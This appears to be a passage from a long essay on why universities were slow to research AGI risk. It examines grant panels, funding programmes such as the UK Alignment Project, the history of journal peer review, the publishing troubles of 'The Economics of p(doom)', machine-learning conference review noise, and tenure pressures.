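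But philosophers' methods can't explain why they started so late, because they could have used the same methods to write these papers decades earlier. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and David Chalmers published his well-known philosophical analysis of it in 2010. Money from outside universities later helped the field grow. Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, who held university posts in philosophy, wrote some of their work on AI as fellows of the Center for AI Safety, a charity, and entered one paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. In a forum comment, Goldstein describes a growing group of academic philosophers working on AI safety and alignment.

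Philosophers also have to publish and win tenure, so those pressures alone can't explain why they seem to have taken up AI risk more readily than political scientists did. Their methods suited the subject better, and a charity was willing to fund the work. The main evidence is one themed journal issue, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

### How work that crosses fields fares

Research on AGI often takes its question from one field and its method from another, and the evidence on how academics reward such work is mixed. The Philadelphia Fed's *Words of Economics*, which tracks the phrases economists have used since 1985, finds that papers with "cutting-edge" language tend to collect more citations than others but are less likely to appear in top economics journals. Overly conservative referees would explain both findings. But some authors may also use fashionable words to make up for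 weaker research, and other researchers may cite them because the topic is popular. New language is also only a rough sign that a paper has borrowed from another field.

Writing about AGI may not bring economists more citations from other disciplines, because nearly everything they have written on it is theory. Between 1970 and 2016, applied papers in leading general economics journals drew a growing share of their citations from outside economics, but theory papers did not.

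Jones limited the difficulty by borrowing only his question from AI safety. Readers who knew nothing about that field could still check his calculations, because economists had been putting a value on risks to life for decades. A researcher who also borrows the method needs referees from both fields, and either may reject the paper for not meeting their own field's standards. Growiec comes closer to borrowing both. He and Klaus Prettner reviewed earlier research on AI and existential risk, much of which, Jones notes, came from outside economics. A journal rejected a paper they wrote together.

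## Research money: from patrons to competitive grants

An economic theorist can often write a paper without a grant, but a professor who needs equipment or funding for students has to persuade somebody to pay. In the 1920s that might have meant persuading one foundation officer, and by the 2000s it usually meant persuading a panel of specialists. If competition for grants kept academics away from AGI and its risks, we would expect more of them to have worked on the subject when money was easier to get.

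### From foundations to national agencies

Between the world wars, the US government paid for little university research outside agriculture. Scientists relied on their universities, and some also received money from foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie, whose officers visited laboratories and asked eminent scientists whom to support. Warren Weaver, who took charge of natural science at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932, believed that biologists needed the methods of physics and chemistry. He funded such work heavily and in 1938 named the new field "molecular biology". One officer could help create a discipline, but a scientist who failed to impress him had few other sources of money. In Britain, the University Grants Committee gave universities block grants from 1919 and let them divide the money themselves.

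During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, spent about half a billion dollars on contracts with universities and companies. In his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush proposed that the government keep paying for basic research in peacetime and let scientists choose their own topics. Congress and President Truman argued for five years over who would control the proposed agency, and Truman signed the law creating the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950. Its budget was $3.5 million in its first full year. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the budget more than tripled in one year, to $134 million, and by 1968 it was close to $500 million.

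AI researchers benefited from both kinds of funding. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500. In 1963 DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office, preferred to pick good people and attach few conditions.

In the 1960s, AI researchers at a few American universities had generous funding and openly pursued human-level intelligence, yet hardly any of them worked on Wiener's question about control. A shortage of grants can't have stopped them, which is a problem for the incentive explanation. Funding explains more about the 1970s, when military sponsors began to demand applications and work on general intelligence suffered.

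Competition increased later, as the number of researchers grew faster than budgets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American medical research, supported about three in ten applications in 2000 and fewer than one in five in 2013, even though Congress had doubled their budget between 1998 and 2003. The average scientist with a PhD won a first major NIH grant at about 36 in 1980 and about 42 in the 2010s, so anyone who planned to take up a risky question once their funding was secure had to wait longer. Computer scientists mostly apply to the NSF, which funded about one proposal in four when *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) compared the two agencies.

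### How a panel turns scores into awards

At the NIH, about three specialists on a panel read each proposal closely and give it preliminary scores. The panel usually drops the weaker half without discussion. It debates the rest, and every member scores them. The agency then averages the scores and ranks each proposal against others the same panel has judged. Officials fund proposals roughly in order until the money runs out. According to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016), the cut-off seldom extends past the top 20% and has been near the top 10% at some institutes. Officials can make exceptions, and 13% of the main research grants the NIH awarded from 2003 to 2007 went to proposals that missed the cut-off.

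Suppose three reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and an agency ranks the proposals by total score. A sound proposal on image recognition gets 4 from each reviewer, for a total of 12. A proposal on the off-switch problem gets 5 from two enthusiasts and 1 from a reviewer who thinks AGI is science fiction, for a total of 11. The image recognition proposal ranks higher, although two of the three reviewers preferred the other one.

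The sceptic's score matters more when the budget is smaller. If the agency can fund 30% of proposals, the cut-off might be 11, and two 5s would be enough whatever score the sceptic gave. If it can fund only 10%, the cut-off might rise to 13, and the off-switch proposal would need at least a 3 from the sceptic.

Now suppose that one specialist in five would give any AGI proposal a 1, and the others would give this one a 5. With a cut-off of 11, the proposal fails only if at least two of its three reviewers are sceptics, which has a probability of about 10%. With a cut-off of 13, it fails if even one is a sceptic, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The smaller budget, by raising the cut-off, makes failure almost five times as likely even though the specialists' opinions are the same.

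The image recognition proposal would also fail at the higher cut-off, since three scores of 4 add up to only 12. Real panels discuss their disagreements, so an enthusiast may persuade the sceptic. The sceptic may also be right, because a score of 1 sometimes means that one reviewer has noticed a fatal flaw the other two missed.

In 1980, Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH for money for three projects. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the result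 in 2007.

Capecchi could ignore the panel only because he had two safer projects to offer it. An AI researcher could similarly win a grant for image recognition and spend some of the time studying off-switches. But Capecchi believed that his funding would have ended abruptly if the gamble had failed. He told the story in his Nobel lecture, an opportunity that researchers whose gambles failed didn't have.

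### Do panels reject unusual research?

Azoulay and colleagues examined whether scientists take more risks when their funder tolerates failure. They studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chose people rather than projects, appointed most of them for five years, and was lenient at the first review. Anyone it dropped received two more years of funding. The study compared the HHMI scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended on agencies such as the NIH, whose typical grant lasted three years and paid for a specified project.

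Azoulay and colleagues weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI scientists and estimated that HHMI's support led to 39% more papers, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as we would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

But HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and it gave them large budgets as well as time. Weighting can correct for differences in past grants and publications, but not for promise that only the selection committee could see. The HHMI scientists also received worse scores than the prize winners on NIH grant applications between 2003 and 2008. The panels may have disliked exploratory work, or scientists with other money may have put less effort into their applications.

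Boudreau and colleagues tested reviewers more directly by helping to run a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned short proposals, out of 150, without knowing who had written them. The team measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale, after adjustments for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text.

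That figure depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the gap was 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The penalty also fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little novelty raised scores. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

Their other main result is more secure because it comes from the random assignment. Reviewers scored proposals close to their own expertise about one point lower than proposals far from it, probably because they could see more faults. Few reviewers would be close to the subject of AGI, so they might score a proposal about it leniently, but it might also lose points for its novelty.

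Many questions about AGI also cross disciplines. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main scheme for basic research from 2010 to 2014. They used the percentages applicants had to assign to their project's fields to score each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mixture of very distant fields. The fitted success rate falls from about 20% at a score of 0 to about 15% at a score of 1, and the pattern held in nearly every discipline. Reviewers may have been unable to judge the whole of a mixed proposal, or the mixed proposals may have been less focused. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody independently measured the proposals' quality.

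The best evidence in favour of panels comes from the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who followed 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* describes how they tested whether panels could predict a project's influence. They compared grants in the same field and year whose holders had similar records. Grants scored about ten percentile points worse received 15% fewer citations and produced 19% fewer highly cited papers. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

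Fang and colleagues reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored in the top 20%, the range in which panels now make most of their decisions. Within that group, the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in output. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a project in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% under random selection. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers pick out the best 20% and that the agency then choose among them by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council had begun to do in one of its programmes.

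The two analyses are compatible. Panels can recognise weak proposals but are poor at ranking strong ones, and when money is scarce the cut-off falls among the strong ones. Both analyses leave out rejected proposals, so they can't show how many good ideas the panels turned away. They also measure success mainly by papers and citations, which favours subjects that already have many researchers to cite the work.

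These penalties seem too small to explain how little research there was on AGI risk. If proposals on the subject had faced the full Australian penalty, agencies would still have funded about seven for every ten similar proposals from a single field. Panels could have had a much larger effect by discouraging people from applying, which no study of submitted proposals can detect. No agency seems to have published how many proposals on AGI risk it received, so we don't know whether panels rejected many or saw very few.

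### Public money for AI safety

Public agencies funded related research before they funded anything aimed at advanced AI. DARPA, for example, started a programme on explainable AI in 2017. The NSF came closer to AGI risk in February 2023, when it invited proposals for research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in about nine grants a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the planned total as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

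The call covered some of what AGI risk researchers worry about. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, and it accepted work on reading a model's internal logic. But it required applicants to validate their methods through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems, so an assistant professor with a purely mathematical idea about off-switches would have had to add an experiment.

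In June 2024, the NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million (Cooper, 2024). About half of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. A Harvard project on the near- and long-term safety of generative AI comes closest to AGI risk, but none of the NSF's 11 published summaries mentions AGI or human extinction. The NSF has since archived the call. According to the grants company Granted AI, the NSF planned a new university forum with DARPA, called AI Forge, for the summer of 2026. Its grants would be worth about $750,000 to $3 million and last at most a year, a short time for training a doctoral student.

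Britain started later and funded research closer to AGI risk. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for research on how AI might disrupt society, Computer Weekly reported. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel chose 20, according to the government's AI Security Institute. Each received up to £200,000. The grants were for protecting infrastructure and other systems that use AI, and had little to do with controlling a superhuman machine.

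The Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025, is much more directly about control, funding research on how to build AI that follows people's intentions and stays under their oversight as it becomes more capable. The government started it with £15 million from a coalition of public, charitable and corporate funders, a week after the White House had called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute funded 60 of them, or at most 7.5%, half the success rate of even the most interdisciplinary proposals in Australia.

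Among the successful applicants were the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behaviour and will now apply this to controlling AI. Hundreds of others also wanted to do such work once there was money for it, as the incentive explanation predicts. Some had probably adapted existing projects to fit the call. In *Choose Your Weapon*, an essay of advice for AI academics, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) treat adjusting one's research to the priorities of the NSF or the European Commission as a familiar compromise. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how many people already cared about AGI risk, but it is good evidence that academics will turn towards the subject for money.

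Whether they stay will depend on the next grant. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for summer 2026. The AI Security Institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A department deciding whether to create a permanent post in the subject has reason to wait.

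### Philanthropy and its reputation

Private donors began earlier. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's centre on the subject at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now spends far more than the public programmes. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $160 million, over four times the Alignment Project's whole budget, to one new organisation, Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when the government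 launched the Alignment Project.

Much of this money goes to organisations outside universities, so not all of it substitutes for academic grants. But it gives researchers a very different way to get funded. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs the approval of only one person besides the official who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, the charity approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The NIH took at least three months to review a proposal when Azoulay and colleagues described its process.

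This resembles the way the Rockefeller Foundation worked under Weaver, with similar strengths and weaknesses. A proposal that three reviewers would score 5, 5 and 1 has a good chance if the grantmaker is one of the enthusiasts, but almost none if the grantmaker is the sceptic, and there are few other funders of that size to try. There may also be no outside specialist to notice a fatal flaw.

Philanthropists filled part of a funding gap, at least in the United States. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF's programme, which suggests that donors didn't drive public money away. But a gap remains, since hundreds of researchers applied to the Alignment Project without success in the same year that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million.

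But donors may also have made the subject look like a movement's cause. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were as wary of alignment researchers as people are of a stranger who wants to convert them. The money probably caused some of that suspicion, because most of the large donors had ties to effective altruism. A young professor with a grant from such a donor might reasonably have worried how it would look to a hiring committee. Nobody seems to have tested whether these grants helped or harmed academic careers.

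The suspicion can't have started with the donors, though, because AI researchers were already afraid of looking like cranks in the 1970s, and large gifts for AI safety began only around 2015. At most, the donors' reputation prolonged the neglect. Their reputation didn't stop the recent growth in safety papers, most of which have no visible tie to the movement's organisations or funders.

Donors, like public agencies, can crowd researchers into fashionable topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in reverse-engineering neural networks "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. In 2024, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more ordinary reasons for the field's appeal, including that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

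## Journals: from editors' judgement to peer review

A theorist who needs no grant still has to publish, and since about the 1970s that has usually meant satisfying anonymous specialist referees. Before then, an editor could often print a paper on a strange subject because he liked it. If referees kept AGI out of the journals, we would expect scholars to have written about it more under the older system.

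### How recent routine refereeing is

In June 1936 Albert Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent *Physical Review*, a leading American physics journal, a paper arguing that gravitational waves don't exist. The editor, John Tate, held it for more than a month and then sent it to a specialist, who wrote ten pages of criticism. Einstein withdrew the paper, complaining that he had not authorized Tate to "show it to specialists before it is printed".

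His anger is easier to understand given the journal practices he was used to. Kennefick (2005), in *Einstein Versus the Physical Review*, found no referee in the journal's logbook for Einstein's two previous papers with Rosen. Tate sent one of them, a famous attack on quantum mechanics, for publication the day after it arrived. In Germany, where Einstein had published for most of his career, the main physics journal rejected no more than 5% or 10% of submissions. Max Planck, one of its editors, said he would rather be blamed for being too gentle than for suppressing "strange opinions".

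But the referee, the cosmologist Howard Robertson, was right. Einstein and Rosen had mistaken a harmless quirk of their coordinates for a physical impossibility. Another journal accepted the paper unchanged, and Einstein reversed its conclusion only at the proof stage, after Robertson had gone through the argument with Einstein's next assistant. Einstein never sent *Physical Review* another research paper, though Blume, later its editor-in-chief, points out that Einstein wrote for another journal that Tate edited.

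*Physical Review* began refereeing every paper only in the 1960s, according to the historian Baldwin's *In referees we trust?* (2017). *Nature* did not systematically use outside referees until 1973, she told The Scholarly Kitchen in *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018). *The Lancet* followed in 1976, according to *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research*, a history of another medical journal. As late as 1989, *The Lancet*'s editors complained that Americans asked "far too much" of peer review.

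Journals turned to outside referees partly because editors were overworked. In 1955 the board of *Science* complained that refereeing hundreds of technical papers was neither pleasant nor a good use of its time, and it began sending them to outside reviewers. Scientists also came to distrust journals that didn't use referees. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, argues that this distrust came from the politics of public money. By 1953 the US government was spending about 25 times as much on science as before the war, and in the economic crisis of the 1970s some legislators asked what they were getting for it. Senator William Proxmire mocked NSF grants for studies of romantic attraction and of why monkeys clench their jaws. Representative John Conlan accused NSF officials of ignoring their own referees and demanded the referees' names.

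At six days of House subcommittee hearings in July 1975, witnesses said that review by fellow specialists was indispensable, and one called it an integral feature of the scientific method. The NSF agreed to show applicants their full reports and to give referees' opinions more weight, but it kept referees' names secret and kept Congress out of decisions on individual grants. The phrase "peer review", which had mostly described grant committees and doctors checking other doctors, spread to journals in the same decade. Baldwin points out that the new name also narrowed who could judge a paper, because a peer has to be a specialist in the author's field, whereas a referee might be any sensible scholar. Foreign journals later adopted peer review partly to keep their American authors.

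The hearings can't have caused all of this, because *Physical Review* and *Nature* had changed their rules before 1975. The hearings are better evidence of why refereeing became a test of respectability than of why it spread. Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, disputes Baldwin's account of the origins of refereeing, citing Royal Society minutes from 1665, but he distinguishes having the idea from applying it systematically. His objection doesn't affect the dates when the big journals made refereeing routine.

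Early writers on AGI benefited from the older system. Turing's 1950 paper appeared in *Mind*, a philosophy journal whose editor, Gilbert Ryle, relied largely on his own judgement, and Good's 1965 article appeared in an annual book series. A modern referee would probably have objected to Turing's admission that he had no very convincing arguments. But hardly anyone else used this freedom to write about machines escaping human control, so referees can't have been the main obstacle in those years. They may have become a bigger obstacle later, when more academics wanted to publish on the subject.

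### Where a paper on an unfamiliar subject fails

Suppose an economist today sends a journal a model of human extinction caused by AI. The editor first decides whether the subject belongs in the journal, based partly on what the journal has published before. A subject that no journal has covered therefore looks out of scope at all of them. An editor who rejects the paper without sending it to reviewers needs to give only a sentence of explanation, so the author learns almost nothing about how to improve it.

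If the editor is interested, she needs referees. A growth theorist can check the equations but may find the assumptions about AI bizarre, while an AI safety researcher may accept those assumptions too easily and be unable to check the equations. Either is likely to ask for data, which is usually reasonable because economists can build a model to support almost any conclusion, but nobody has data on AI that hasn't been built. Growiec, the economist who wants a new journal for transformative AI, says that editors prefer to avoid risk and that small changes to an established model are much easier to publish.

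Then one hostile report can get the paper rejected, because editors with far more submissions than space have little reason to overrule a referee. Robertson warned of this in the 1930s, when he wrote in another report to Tate that a scientist of good standing had more right to be heard "than any single referee has to throttle".

A rejected author can go to another journal, so a referee's veto mostly delays publication. Suppose a journal publishes a paper only if both referees approve. If each referee has an 80% chance of liking a conventional paper, the journal accepts it 64% of the time, and it needs about 1.6 attempts on average. If each has a 50% chance of liking an unfamiliar one, the journal accepts it 25% of the time, and it needs four attempts. At six months an attempt, the conventional paper takes about nine months and the unfamiliar one two years. A full professor can wait that long,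 but an assistant professor with a tenure decision approaching may choose another subject.

Novel papers also take longer to gain recognition after publication. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined research articles from 2001 across all the sciences. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and rated it more novel if those journals came from distant fields. About 11% of papers made any new combination. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% over roughly fifteen years, but less likely in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of recent citations per article) than their other features would predict.

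A paper that combined growth theory with the philosophy of AI would probably have counted as novel by this measure. But the study covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it can't show how many good ones referees kept from publication. Delayed citation also can't fully explain why universities did little AI safety research, since ETO found that safety articles had more citations than the average AI article.

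In economics the delay matters because a few journals have so much influence over careers. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed economists whom the top 35 American departments had hired on the tenure track. Among those with similar numbers of publications elsewhere, economists with one article in the five most prestigious journals received tenure at a 90% higher rate than those with none. The rate was 260% higher with two articles and 370% higher with three. Some of this gap must reflect better research, since the five journals do reject many weak papers. But Heckman and Moktan also found that a substantial share of influential work appears elsewhere, so departments that rely on the five are using an unreliable test. Young economists can be put off writing about AGI simply because they have never seen a paper on it in those journals.

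### The case of "The Economics of p(doom)"

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth after AI takes over the main decisions, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. They find that even a low risk justifies large spending on AI safety, and that if nobody can remove the risk completely, the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI.

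Growiec has described the attempts to publish it. Audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well, but seven journals desk-rejected it. One was *Futures*, which describes itself as a journal for the interdisciplinary study of futures and foresight. It replied that the results were of potential interest but the topic was outside its scope. An eighth journal sent the paper to two referees and then rejected it. One referee complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and had no empirical support, and that it was "overly absolute" to assume an AI takeover would be irreversible. The same referee said the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (whether a machine lets people correct it) were too abstract and came with no practical way of achieving either. The other referee wrote four short sentences, including a complaint that the paper lacked basic factual support.

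The objection about probabilities is the weakest of these reasons for rejection. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from past cases, but Growiec replies that the main result holds in most circumstances even if the chance is very small. A sharper referee would have questioned how the model values wealth. Growiec and Prettner assume that extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing to well-being, and they acknowledge that without this limit, a sufficiently rich future could outweigh the risk of extinction. A referee could also have asked whether safety research works, because a planner who might pay a great deal to remove a risk would still have no reason to fund research that barely reduces it.

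The complaint about definitions is half right. In the April 2026 version, Growiec and Prettner define alignment as the compatibility of an AI's goals with humanity's long-run flourishing, and they admit that humanity doesn't know its own goals exactly. Nobody could use that definition to test a machine, but economists reason about "welfare" with definitions just as abstract. It was also unreasonable to ask for a practical method of alignment, since a paper can estimate what a solution would be worth without providing one.

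The referee's strongest objection was to the assumption that an AI takeover would be irreversible. Growiec answered with a joke about film heroes who defeat the machines, but the assumption matters because people who could regain control would have less to lose from a takeover. The 2026 version defends the assumption by arguing that AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's. That is a reason to think recovery would be difficult, but a model could include a small chance of it, and a fair editor might have asked for that revision.

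The desk rejections are harder to judge. Many economics journals refuse around half of their submissions without review. If all seven journals did so at random, about one paper in 128 would be refused by every one of them. At a refusal rate of 70%, about one in twelve would. So the record looks unusual, but editors don't choose at random, and a paper that one editor dislikes will often put off the next for the same reason. Growiec names only one of the seven journals, so readers can't tell how ambitious the other submissions were. He suggests that extinction frightens editors, but gives no direct evidence. This is one frustrated author's account, and the editors and referees haven't published theirs.

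*Economic Modelling*, an established journal outside the top five, eventually published the article in 2026, according to Growiec's list of publications. In the April version, Growiec and Prettner thank two anonymous reviewers and the editor, Angus Chu, who works on economic growth and so was well placed to find suitable referees. They also softened the abstract, which described current efforts in AI safety as "vastly insufficient" in 2025 and as "insufficient" in 2026. The introduction still describes an "alarming underinvestment". Whether referees asked for the change isn't public. The paper needed at least nine submissions, but the April version came only 13 months after the first public one, which is quick for economics.

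Other journals have accepted work on the same danger. The Lithuanian journal *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* published Growiec's *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) before the trouble with the joint paper began. Charles Jones's 2024 article weighing extinction risk against growth appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, which is prestigious but isn't one of the five, and Jones was already one of the best-known growth theorists. A researcher who replied to Growiec's account had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and thought work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. If that is typical, referees may object more to catastrophes that nobody has observed than to AI as a topic.

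Growiec's experience also suggests that journals can be more cautious than funders. Poland's National Science Centre had funded the project under the title "Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?".

### Faster and noisier review in machine learning

Machine learning researchers get decisions much faster than economists do. In 2021, NeurIPS made its decisions four months after its submission deadline, and NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers 28 days for their first reports. With three big conferences a year, an author can submit a rejected paper to the next one within weeks or months. Economists circulate working papers much as machine learning researchers post preprints, but economists can wait years for the acceptance that hiring committees count.

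This speed depends on a lot of unpaid work. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper and four per reviewer. ICML then received 26,600 submissions, the most of any machine learning conference up to that point. *Rejoinder* (2026) attributes the growth partly to researchers' use of AI. The next ICLR seems likely to receive more than 60,000 submissions.

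NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on luck. In 2014 its programme chairs gave about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, where committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed under a different committee. Decisions were already quite random in 2014, and the conference's growth up to 2021 had not made them noticeably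 more so.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. When Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers, though rejected papers with lower scores tended to have less influence. Like the NIH's panels, the reviewers could recognise weak work but couldn't rank good work.

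Some of this randomness is useful for an unusual subject. If every committee shared the same prejudice against AGI, consistent committees would reject the same papers each time. Cortes and Lawrence warn more generally that consistency is good only if the decisions are also correct. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, three more attempts, a year's worth, would get up to 38% of rejected papers accepted even if nobody improved them. Resubmitting probably helps safety papers as much as any others, although nobody seems to have checked whether the paired committees treated safety papers differently.

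Conference decisions may become more arbitrary as conferences keep growing. *Position* (2026) points out that conferences usually promise a chance to present each accepted paper in person, so the size of the hall limits how many they can accept. If submissions triple and the hall stays the same, the acceptance rate has to fall. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that stricter selection would have made the 2021 decisions more random, because the committees would have been choosing among strong papers. Reviewers with less time for each paper may also rely more on whether it looks familiar.

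Organisers have started to restrict who may submit. For 2027, ICLR allows at most 20 papers per author and limits submissions from people who have never published at a major venue, because they can't supply enough qualified reviewers, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). The limit on new authors will mostly affect beginners and people writing poor papers with AI, but also economists and philosophers with a first paper on controlling AI, which journals in their own disciplines may be just as reluctant to take.

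## Careers: tenure, job shortages and publication counts

A rejected paper does the most harm to academics who don't yet have a permanent job. Whether the risk of rejection kept young academics away from AGI depends on how universities decide whom to keep, which has changed a great deal since the 1920s.

### How universities came to count papers

In early twentieth-century America, a university's president or donors could usually dismiss a professor they disliked. Stanford forced out the economist Edward Ross in 1900 after Jane Stanford, the founder's widow, objected to his political speeches. Partly because of such cases, professors formed the American Association of University Professors in 1915. In 1940 it agreed on a statement on tenure with an association of colleges. Under its terms, a university could try out a new teacher for at most seven years, after which it had to offer a permanent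 post or let the teacher go. To dismiss someone with tenure, it needed adequate cause or a genuine financial emergency. The statement was meant to protect people with unpopular opinions, but it also made a young academic's career depend on one decision at a fixed date.

The pressure to publish is older than this system. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) traces the phrase "publish or perish" to 1927. For about 25 years after the Second World War, though, academic jobs were fairly easy to find. American colleges grew from about 3.6 million students in 1959 to 8 million in 1969, and they had to hire quickly. The number of doctorates they awarded each year also rose, from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 30,000 in 1970. Enrolment then grew more slowly, while the number of new doctorates stayed high.

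The shortage of posts has lasted. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites a study which found that evolutionary biologists hired as junior researchers by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had published 22. Longer author lists probably explain some of the rise. In the United States, most university and college teachers are no longer even on the tenure track, according to a physicist's newsletter post, *On Getting Tenure*.

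Hiring committees with too many good applicants also gained easier ways to compare them. In 1964 Eugene Garfield's company began selling the Science Citation Index, which lists the later papers that cite each earlier one. Garfield had proposed it mainly as a way to search the literature, but it also let anyone count how often a scientist's work was cited. In Britain, the University Grants Committee began grading departments' research in 1986 and using the grades to divide up money. Specialists judged the work, and for many years each academic could submit at most four publications, so a long list was no advantage. But the panels were organised by discipline, so departments had a reason not to hire anyone whose subject their panel might not recognise.

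In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* publications with at least *h* citations each. Someone with five papers cited 30, 12, 5, 4 and 2 times has an h-index of 4. Hirsch suggested that about 12 might be typical for a physicist getting tenure at a major American research university. That score is hard to reach in a subject with few researchers. The index is also easy to manipulate. Smaldino and McElreath describe researchers who posted six fake papers citing their own work, and whose Google Scholar scores then rose dramatically.

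These changes can't have started the neglect of AGI risk, because universities already neglected it in the 1960s, when academic jobs were plentiful. Job shortages may have prolonged it, but probably more in philosophy or physics than in computer science, where people who didn't get a university post could usually find a good job in a company.

### A junior scholar's choice

Suppose the assistant professor who wants to study off-switches is choosing between that and a standard topic. To use invented numbers, each submission takes six months, and a journal accepts 25% of papers on standard topics and 10% of papers on unusual ones. On average, the standard paper would need four submissions and take two years, while the unusual one would need ten and take five years.

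In *Season 1, Episode 1 (Scaling Down)*, a newsletter post about starting a tenure-track job at Auburn University, Huseynov writes that he has "roughly six years" to earn tenure. If a department spends the last year collecting outside opinions and voting, our assistant professor has about five years, or ten attempts at publishing a given paper. The average wait for an unusual paper is also about five years. Its chance of success within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, compared with 94% for a standard paper.

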